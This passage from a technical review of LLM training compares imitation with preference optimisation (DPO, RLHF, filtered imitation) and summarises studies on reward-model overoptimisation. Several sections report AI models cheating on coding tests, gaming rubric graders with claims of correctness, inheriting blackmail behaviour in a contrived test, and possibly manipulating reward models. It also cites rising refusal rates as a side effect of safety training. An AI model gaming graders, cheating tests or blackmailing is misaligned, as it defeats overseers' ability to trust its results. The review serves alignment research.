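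They first proved that, in an idealised case, fitting a reward model and then optimising it leads to the same policy as fitting the policy directly. This requires that the reward model can represent exactly those rewards that correspond to available policies, and that training finds the optimum with both methods. The two methods then agree because each reward function has one optimal policy, given by the exponential formula, and that policy's probabilities determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt.

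Their experiments used the Reddit summaries again, with Pythia, a family of small open models. Both methods used the same imitation-trained starting model, human comparisons and DPO loss. For the direct method, they applied the loss to the human comparisons. For the other, they fitted a reward model to those comparisons, drew 25 summaries per post from the policy, and applied the loss to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the second method's summaries, by 10 to 12 percentage points in one set of runs. The second method even improved a policy that had already been trained with DPO on the same comparisons, without new human data.

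They favour the explanation that checking an answer is simpler than producing one. In a maze, for example, checking a solution only requires confirming that the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas producing one requires a policy that picks the right turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones. A reward model can therefore learn a fairly simple rule for good summaries from a limited number of comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that does well by that rule. DPO has to search among all possible policies, including many that no simple rule would favour. The reward model adds the useful assumption that a simple rule explains the preferences.

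In support of this, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy chose among its summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size. They also found evidence against two other explanations. Adding enough prompts to nearly triple the training set barely improved the result, so the reward models' advantage doesn't seem to come from additional samples alone. The advantage also remained when all the comparisons came from a single policy, so it doesn't seem to come from learning from more varied data.

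They also tested tasks on which checking should be no easier than writing. When they asked for two-word summaries, the advantage of using a reward model fell to about one percentage point. In another test, they scored each summary by how many words it shared, in order, with a human-written reference. Anyone who can compute that score must have the reference, and could get a perfect score by copying it. The advantage disappeared in this test.

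The explanation predicts both results, but neither is decisive. A learned reward model has no access to the reference for a new post, so it may have been a poor judge in the second test. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found the least evidence against this explanation. The explanation also compares two ways of using preferences, neither of which involves copying human answers. Swamy and colleagues expect a similar argument to hold for demonstrations, where a learner can infer a reward from what the demonstrator does and then optimise it.

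### Christiano's defence

Optimising human preferences needs more than better answers to justify its risks. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, explained why he thought it was worth them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train it to produce actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into difficulties and possibly fail completely, because people find consequences hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct.

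He wanted to build the simple version anyway because the proposed improvements have the same parts. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, so a model must still learn from expensive human judgements. Most machine learning researchers he had spoken to before 2017 thought this was impractical. Building RLHF showed that it was practical, and gave researchers real failures to study instead of hypothetical ones.

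Christiano also answers the charge that RLHF is less safe than imitation. He thinks it is probably false for equally useful models, though he is uncertain and suspects the difference in safety is small. Comparing equally useful models matters, since an imitator may be safer only because it is less capable, and a developer who compensates by using a larger pretrained model takes on whatever risks that model brings.

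The most debated objection was that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so speeds up the development of dangerous systems. One commenter estimated that ChatGPT led to something like $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that a ChatGPT trained by imitation on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of acceleration, but if imitation worked nearly as well in 2023, RLHF then had only small benefits to weigh against its risks, and the case for it rested mainly on what it would make possible later.

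### Rewarding good conduct at OpenAI

An experiment on more recent models supports a different part of the case. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding good behaviour in some situations improves it in others. They generated realistic conversations to test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and gave each conversation criteria for a good response. They trained one model with 5% of its reinforcement learning on these conversations and the rest on OpenAI's standard mixture. They trained a baseline model with the same amount of computation on the standard mixture alone.

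One of their examples shows the effect. A user who is about to stop taking a benzodiazepine while home alone says they don't need a doctor and asks for some calm films. The baseline suggests five films and tells the user to check in with someone if they feel rough. The other model warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and urges the user to talk to a doctor or pharmacist, then suggests some gentle films for someone already on a supervised plan.

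The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations separate from its training data, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. When the added conversations were all about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, which tempt a model to cheat the tests, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. This is good evidence that optimising a reward in one field can make a model more honest in others.

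Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a control that kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead. None of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly, so the gains came from the reward rather than the subject matter. Some of the gain came with added caution, as refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations. But where neither model refused, the trained one still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 evaluations built from real user traffic.

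The other model's good behaviour was also harder to undo. When the researchers preceded the conversation with a prompt telling the model to give bad medical guidance, the average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.40 to 0.14 for the baseline and from 0.46 to 0.34 for the other model.

The study didn't compare optimisation with imitation. Its baseline was also trained by reinforcement learning, and no model learned from demonstrations of good answers to the same conversations. The rewards were also based on written criteria, not human comparisons. The study is evidence against the idea that optimising a reward generally makes behaviour worse, but it can't show that imitating equally good answers would have worked less well.

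### When people are poor judges

The case for optimising preferences depends on people being able to tell which answer is better. A patient can say which of two explanations of a diagnosis is clearer, but often not which is correct, so a model optimised on patients' choices will learn to be clear whether or not it is right. Optimisation also tends to find answers that fool the people judging them. A cardiologist's written answers would contain medical knowledge that patients' comparisons could not supply. In fields like this, imitating experts may be both better and safer, at least until the model needs to go beyond what experts can write.

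The usual reply is that judges can have help. Stiennon and colleagues suggest training AI systems to help people evaluate answers quickly and accurately, and Christiano would give judges better tools and study how well models generalise from fields where feedback is reliable. Before Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, the team there had begun to study simple settings in which people needed AI systems to solve parts of a task. Such help relies on the idea that checking a criticism can be easier than coming up with it. Someone who couldn't find the error in a fifty-line proof may be able to confirm it once an assistant points to line 31. But developers have to train the assistant too, and if they train it on human judgements, the method works only where people can judge a criticism more reliably than they could judge the original answer.

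## The view that the two methods differ less than they seem

Some researchers doubt that the choice between imitation and optimising preferences matters as much as advocates of either method assume. Under certain conditions one can derive each method from the other, and several experiments suggest that imitation determines much of a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning begins.

### RLHF as Bayesian inference

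Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start by pointing out that without the KL penalty, the best possible policy would give all its probability to the highest-scoring answer. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward were perfect. For example, a model that had learned which bedtime story people like best would tell only that story.

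With the penalty, the best policy is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward / β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Bayes' rule likewise multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales. In RLHF, the starting model is the prior, and exp(reward / β) takes the place of the probability of the evidence.

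The simplest case is a rule that only permits or forbids replies. Suppose the starting model answers an angry customer politely 60% of the time, curtly 30% of the time, and with a swear word the other 10%. Forbidding swear words leaves the polite and curt replies in the same proportion to each other, so they rise to 67% and 33%. A developer could get the same result without training by drawing replies from the starting model and discarding those that contain a swear word.

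Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF works because it moves the model towards a sensible target distribution, and that maximising reward has little to do with it. Maximising reward alone makes language models repetitive and less fluent. A method called generative distributional control, which approaches a target distribution without reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to RLHF's. Imitation also moves a model towards a target, the distribution of the demonstrations. On this account, the methods differ mainly in whether developers specify the target with examples or with a starting model and a score.

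That difference still matters, because a Bayesian update is only as reliable as its evidence. If a reward model badly overrates a rare answer, the correct update gives that answer almost all the probability, even though the evidence is false. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they take the reward model as given, and that language models can exploit its errors.

### Imitating the preferred answers

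Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, derive the reward model itself from imitation. Suppose that a policy has the form of the RLHF optimum with β at 1:

π_r(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)) / Z, where Z = (sum over answers y) π₀(y) × exp(r(y))

Now choose the scores r so that this policy imitates the answers people preferred. If people preferred answer A to answer B, the imitation loss on A is

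−log π_r(A) = −r(A) + log Z − log π₀(A)

The last term doesn't depend on r, so it has no effect on the fit. Z is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. Xiao and colleagues replace it with a sum over just A and B, each with a weight of one half. Apart from a constant, the loss is then

−r(A) + log(exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = −log P(A preferred to B)

This is the standard Bradley–Terry loss for fitting a reward model. The reinforcement learning stage then trains the language model to match π_r. In this sense, RLHF imitates the preferred answers through a reward model.

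Xiao and colleagues say that RLHF and fine-tuning on the preferred answers would reach the same policy only with complete data and unlimited computation. In practice, RLHF usually works better because it concentrates probability on the answers that score highly, while imitation spreads it over all the answers in the data, including mediocre ones.

Using two answers in place of all of them creates another gap, which unlimited data wouldn't close. Suppose that both answers in each comparison come from the starting model, and one answer has a starting probability of one in a million and a score 10 points above all the others. This answer can win only the comparisons in which it appears, so it can make up at most about two in a million of the preferred answers. A perfect imitator of the preferred answers would give it no more often than that. The RLHF optimum, with β at 1, would give it about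 2% of the time, roughly ten thousand times as often. The equivalence therefore fails for rare answers with very high scores, where an error in the reward model does the most damage.

### Filtered imitation as reinforcement learning

The two methods are most similar when a model is trained to imitate its own best answers. Lambert describes the usual procedure, rejection sampling, in which the current model produces several answers, a reward model selects the best, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the selected answers with the same loss as in imitation. Llama 2's developers used it to train their chat models. For tasks that have a correct answer, a program can replace the reward model in selecting answers.

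The mathematics is short. Let R(y) be 1 if answer y passes the filter and 0 if it fails. The model's average reward on a prompt is

J = (sum over answers y) π(y) × R(y)

Reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction that raises J. Because ∇π(y) = π(y) × ∇ log π(y), that direction is

∇J = (sum over answers y) π(y) × R(y) × ∇ log π(y)

The reinforcement learning gradient is an average over the model's own answers. Answers that fail contribute nothing, and each answer y that passes contributes ∇ log π(y), the same update that imitation would make if a person had written it. If three of ten sampled answers pass, imitating those three moves the model in the same direction as a reinforcement learning step based on all ten.

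Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change this direction on average. The probabilities of all answers sum to one, so the average of ∇ log π(y) over the model's own answers is zero, and so is any constant multiple of it. Swamy and colleagues use the same fact to analyse a method that looks like preference training. The method treats the demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own current answer as the rejected one. In the simplest version of this method, the average update is exactly the same as in plain imitation.

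Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an early example of filtered imitation in *STaR*. They had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write out its reasoning on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, such as where people put grapes just before checking out. They kept the reasoning that led to the right option, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. When the model got a question wrong, they told it the answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and added the result to the training data without the hint. The final model got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model about thirty times as large.

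Zelikman and colleagues describe their method as an approximation to reinforcement learning. One reason is that they take many training steps on each batch of answers, whereas the derivation holds exactly only while the answers come from the current model. After the first update, the data are slightly out of date. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that imitating filtered data still raises a lower bound on the average reward. If μ is the model that wrote the data, then

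J = (average over μ's answers) R(y) × π(y)/μ(y) ≥ (average over μ's answers) R(y) × (1 + log(π(y)/μ(y)))

because no positive number x is smaller than 1 + log x. The only part of the right-hand side that training can change is the average of R(y) × log π(y), which is the imitation objective on the answers that passed. The two sides are equal when π and μ are the same and can drift apart as training continues. For demonstrations that people wrote, μ may be very different from the model from the start, so the bound may be too loose to be much use.

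Dropping the failures also matters in practice when the data are old. The loss can keep pushing a failed answer's probability towards zero, because log π has no lower bound, and this can wreck the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that training only on successes avoids the problem, which helps to explain why developers find filtered imitation so stable.

Filtered imitation can still be exploited. The filter in *STaR* checks only the final option, and each question has five, so a model that guesses and then invents a justification will pass about one time in five. Training then reinforces that justification along with the sound ones. Hubinger and colleagues were right to count training on a model's highest-scoring outputs as essentially reinforcement learning. Safety depends more on who wrote the answers and how strictly they were selected than on whether the loss is called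 imitation.

### Gemini with and without reinforcement learning

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) compares real policies rather than the ideal ones in the formal results. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's own SFT data. They then compared them with the production versions, which had also been through the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning.

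In one set of tests, the models faced single-prompt dilemmas, and another language model judged how often they made the wrong decision and how often they seemed aware of being tested. Other tests measured how often the models helped with harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones that looked harmful. The researchers also ran both kinds of model on 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers.

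To measure cheating, the researchers put each model in a coding environment and asked it to make an algorithm run faster. They timed the result with a script that the model couldn't edit, and used a language model to judge whether each attempt involved cheating.

The researchers were surprised that the two kinds of model behaved very similarly across the tests, including the one for cheating. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together. The similarity is fairly strong evidence against the assumption that a model cheats only because its own training rewarded cheating. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning left the models' motives unchanged, since two models can cheat equally often even if only one of them is seeking reward.

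One reader objected that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, in which case removing it would change little. The OpenAI experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues supports this objection, because devoting 5% of reinforcement learning to good conduct improved most measures of it. Another reader asked how much of the effect came from pretraining alone, which the comparison doesn't separate from SFT. Google DeepMind doesn't extend its finding to other model families and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

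### Where models get their opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four pretrained models through both stages of training to see when the models acquired their views on contested subjects. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and had 3 to 8 billion parameters. For the imitation stage, the researchers used either WildChat, a set of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. They then trained the models with PPO, DPO or SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the starting model as a reference. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used public datasets.

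At regular points in training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 92%.

Imitation changed the models' stances early, and the direction depended on the dataset. When the smallest Llama model trained on WildChat, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and neared its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, neutrality hardly changed, but support rose by 0.15. Neither dataset was compiled to teach opinions, but the model shifted towards the most common stance in each. About 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca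 answers were supportive.

Preference training then had much less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the change "minimal", which slightly understates it. For abortion, immigration and climate change, most of the shifts they report after training on UltraFeedback were 0.13 or smaller. But support on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, more than training on Alpaca had moved support on immigration.

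They suspected that the datasets were responsible, since the preferred and rejected answers mostly differed in tone, length or style and took much the same stance. To test this, they had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. For the smallest Llama model on immigration, the results depended on the algorithm:

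| Algorithm | Effect of preferring supportive answers |
| --- | --- |
| PPO | No change in support |
| SimPO | Support rose by 0.15 |
| DPO | Support rose by 0.53 |

When the preferred answers opposed immigration instead, DPO moved the model only partway, and opposition did not become its main stance. PPO again barely moved the model, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. A smaller penalty weight allowed larger shifts.

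A strong preference signal can override much of what a model learned by imitation, at least when the penalty allows it and the starting model already leans toward the preferred answers. The finding that imitation sets a model's values describes common datasets and settings, but a developer who wanted to change a model's opinions by preference training could often do so. The models studied were also small, and political stances may not behave like a tendency to cheat.

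Evidence from a third family of models is similar but also mixed. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a set of harmful requests. The pretrained model gave an unsafe answer to 39.0% of them. Imitation training accounted for nearly all of the reduction in unsafe answers, bringing the Instruct version's rate down to 3.0%. DPO then made the model less safe, and reinforcement learning partly reversed this, leaving the final rate at 3.9%.

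But the Olmo developers also released versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no imitation in between. Their unsafe rates ranged from 10.3% for training on following instructions to 55.7% for training on general tasks. The rates varied widely with what the training rewarded, but the versions also differed in their data, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

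### When another model writes the demonstrations

In all these experiments, the models learned to imitate text written largely by other models. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which had already been through RLHF. Bhatia and colleagues think their models became neutral because of GPT-3.5's tendency to give neutral, refusal-like answers. Values that seem to come from imitation may therefore come from the earlier preference training of another model.

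Such data are now common. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) explains that expert demonstrations are expensive and slow to collect, so developers of research agents use answers from stronger models or from the model they are training. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for agents in the physical world, describes a clear case. The developers first trained a model by reinforcement learning and had it write solutions to many problems. They kept the solutions that passed the check used to assign rewards during training. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model, which had not been through reinforcement learning, on those solutions.

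The safety argument for imitation is weaker when a model imitates another model instead of a human. Cohen and Hutter's premises are about what humans would do, so they don't cover this case. If the imitated model has learned to exploit its grader, a perfect imitator will do the same.

Google DeepMind investigated this kind of inheritance in a follow-up from June 2026, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* The researchers had noticed that removing answers with an unwanted trait from the SFT data often left the trait in the model. They studied three traits of Gemini: insisting that the year can't be 2026, resorting to blackmail in a contrived test, and expressing distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.

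Researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of answers to 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, the fine-tuned model doubted the date and engaged in blackmail. It did little of either when trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models. The prompts were the same, so the difference came from the model that wrote the answers. Distress depended more on the choice of prompts than on which model answered them.

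The researchers then mixed the two sets of answers. On 734 of the prompts, at least one of the answers mentioned a date, and these turned out to be crucial:

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Does the student doubt the date? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| Removed | Gemini | Yes |

Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 role-play prompts. Replacing the teacher's answers on a small part of the data removed the trait, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. This is probably because the student learns different behaviour from replacement answers, whereas after a deletion it generalises from the teacher's other answers. The researchers couldn't tell whether those other answers contained milder versions of the trait or conveyed a general character that the trait fitted.

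Models can also pass on traits through data unrelated to those traits. In the standard experiment, which *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, have it write sequences of numbers, remove any mention of owls, and fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the numbers. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, found that students acquire their teachers' preferences and sometimes their misaligned behaviour. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) finds the effect much weaker when teacher and student are different models. It is therefore unlikely to explain the Gemini results, because Flash and Pro did not start from the same weights.

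Google DeepMind showed that a student can pick up its teacher's habits and that deleting the obvious examples may not help, but not that reinforcement learning had given the teacher those habits. *OPD Before RL* (2026) comes closer to showing how imitation can prepare a model to exploit a reward. It trained a model on science questions, using a language model to grade each answer against a rubric. In one version, the model first imitated answers that a teacher had written to satisfy the rubric, and then went through reinforcement learning. By step 600, 75.2% of its answers contained the kind of phrase that refers to the rubric or claims the answer is correct. In another version, the first stage was on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from a teacher's guidance on answers the student has written, and only 1.7% of the model's answers contained such phrases.

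The developers then graded the flagged answers again, telling the grader to give no credit for merely claiming to meet the criteria. The average score of the model that had started with imitation fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other model's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Both models had been through reinforcement learning with a rubric, so the reward alone doesn't explain the difference. The demonstrations had given the first model a habit that the grader overrated, and reinforcement learning made that habit much more common.

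## How far a reward model can be optimised before quality falls

Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The third answer also has a feature, such as a confident tone, that labelers tend to like but that adds nothing to its quality. The reward model scores each answer at 0.6 times its true quality, plus 0.4 if it has that feature. The scores are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest score. This example simplifies one in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026).

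The exponential formula for the optimal policy gives these results as the penalty weight β falls:

| β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

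The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, while the true quality rises and then falls. At first, most of the probability that moves goes from the second answer to the first, which improves quality. The third answer also becomes more likely relative to the first, by a factor of 2.7 when β is 0.1, but it starts with so little probability that this does little harm. Once the second answer has almost disappeared, the policy can raise its proxy reward only by moving probability from the first answer to the third, which lowers the true quality by half a point for every point of probability moved. When β is 0.02, the probability of the third answer relative to the first is 148 times what it was before optimisation.

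The turning point has a simple description. Write t for 1/β. As t increases, the probability of each answer changes at the rate π(y) × (r(y) − average r), so the average quality changes at the rate

(average of quality × r) − (average quality) × (average r)

This is the covariance of quality and proxy reward across the policy's current answers. Quality improves as long as the better answers among these tend to get higher proxy rewards, and it peaks when they no longer do. In the example, quality peaks at a β of about 0.09.

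Testing the reward model on the starting model's answers would not reveal the problem. The reward model would score the better answer higher in 92% of pairs of different answers from the starting model, but it would score the worse answer higher in almost every pair from the policy at a β of 0.02.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies with PPO at a range of KL penalties and had people judge the results. The summaries improved with light optimisation but got worse with heavy optimisation. For the most heavily optimised policies, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

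### A model in place of the human judges

Finding the peak takes many human judgements, because each point on the curve needs enough of them to detect small differences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. Their "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and they defined its score as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies against the proxies, using either best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the gold score throughout. Most of the policies had 1.2 billion parameters, and all had first learned to imitate human demonstrations.

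One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it scored highest an answer about a tornado, a "swirling cloud of swirling air", with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. That answer still had the highest proxy score at n = 1,000. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

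Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. Rank the starting model's possible answers by proxy score and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If there are no ties, the best of n answers lands at position u with density n × u^(n−1), whereas a single answer has density 1. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio:

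KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

since log u averages −1/n for the best of n.

| n | KL (nats) | d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 adds only about 4 nats, so best-of-n is an expensive way to move far from the starting model.

### The two fitted laws

For best-of-n, the gold score relative to the starting model fitted

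R(d) = d(a − b d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The slope is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/(2b). The peak therefore comes at a KL of a²/(4b²), with a gold score of a²/(4b). At d = a/b, or four times the peak's KL, the whole gain is gone. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, for example, the best n would be about 150, but it would take about 24 million answers per prompt to bring the score back to where it started.

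For reinforcement learning, the law was

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

with different values of a and b. Here the slope is a − b log d − b, which is zero at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b × exp(a/b − 1). The gain vanishes at d = exp(a/b), or about 7.4 times the peak's KL. Because a/b is in an exponent, small changes in b move the peak a long way. Raising a/b by one multiplies the KL at the peak by 7.4.

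Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying various curves and keeping the ones that fitted best, rather than deriving them from a theory. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the starting model. The best-of-n formula has better support, since they chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

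### What moved the peak

Larger proxy reward models could withstand more optimisation before quality fell. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fitted every proxy, and only b fell with size. With larger proxies, quality therefore peaked at a higher level and further from the starting model.

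More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Models at the threshold lacked data rather than training time. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, the same number of training examples as the four passes, reduced it to 0.655. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or data.

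Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. The result would be reassuring if it held in general, but they tested only two sizes.

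Gao et al. ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL, but its gold score did not measurably improve. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller KL, so it affected the gold score much as stopping early would. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings, whereas Lambert writes in his textbook that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given KL.

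Reinforcement learning also took far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same damage. Some changes to a policy increase its KL without affecting either score, so 10 nats of KL may represent much more optimisation in one method than in another. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

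They also used their law to estimate the value of collecting fresh labels. Suppose a developer covers a distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same and distances add up, the final score is

k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

The gain over a single stage is b × d × log k, so each doubling of k, the number of reward models, adds the same amount. The gain can't keep growing this way indefinitely, because the law fails at very short distances. Gao and colleagues did not test the predicted gain.

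### Selection on noise

A simple account of overoptimisation is that the proxy equals the true reward plus random error, and that choosing the highest scores partly means choosing lucky errors. In the same way, the students with the best marks in an exam are usually a little less good than their marks suggest. Gao and colleagues give a formula for this effect. Let the true reward X and the error Z be independent and normally distributed. Among answers whose proxy score is c, the average true reward is

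average X + (c − average X − average Z) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the error varies as much as the true reward, the fraction at the end is one half. Answers that score 4 points above average are then only 2 points better than average, and answers that score 8 points above average are 4 points better. Because the fraction is always positive, optimising a proxy with this kind of error always raises the true reward on average, though by less than the proxy score rises.

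The gold scores in the experiments did fall, so either the errors had a different distribution or they depended systematically on the answers. The three answers at the start of this section illustrate the second possibility, because the large error belongs to a bad answer that the starting model rarely gives. Gao and colleagues attribute the steady shortfall between proxy and gold scores mainly to noise, and the eventual fall, which b measures, mainly to unfamiliar answers like this one. Optimisation moves the policy away from the answers on which the reward model was trained, and patterns that held among those answers stop holding. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that superficial signs of quality then dominate the score. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that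 length is good without limit.

A capable policy might also work out how its reward model behaves and deliberately manipulate it, which the experiments could not test. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the laws might not hold for stronger ones. Their policies dated from 2022 and had at most 6 billion parameters, so the warning applies to any use of the fitted curves to predict how today's models will behave.

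### The same curve without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that too much optimisation also lowers quality in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, that apply different loss functions to the same quantities. They ran each method with seven penalty weights and used GPT-4 to judge how often the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

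As the KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell. When the penalty was weak, performance often peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data and then declined, so this was not the usual overfitting from repeated examples. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less, and little or not at all with IPO. Correcting for answer length during training did not remove the problem.

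Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The experiment is therefore good evidence for a peak, but not for one formula over the other. *RePO* (2025) found that the law also describes a direct method that has no starting model to measure distance from. The paper replaced d with the average margin by which the policy favours preferred answers over rejected ones.

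The cause in DPO is somewhat different from the cause in RLHF. The DPO loss compares only the two answers in each pair, so it does not constrain the probabilities of all the other answers. Suppose a dataset contains two comparisons for one prompt, with one labeler preferring answer A to B and another preferring B to A. If the starting model gave A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the new policy also gives them equal probability. The policy could produce each of them half the time, or it could produce each 1% of the time and produce an answer C, which no labeler has seen, the other 98% of the time.

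Rafailov and colleagues checked this on a toy task in which a small network chose a sequence of actions and learned from one comparison between two sequences. All three methods made the two compared sequences less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences outside the comparison. A direct method can make an unseen answer more likely without scoring it, whereas RLHF reinforces such an answer only if the reward model gives it a high score.

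### Larger models since 2025

Both experiments used models that are small by current standards. The closest recent replication, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), uses a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192.

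They first derived how much improvement is possible at all. Suppose the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a policy whose KL from the starting model is K, a standard inequality limits the average gain, for any positive number t, to

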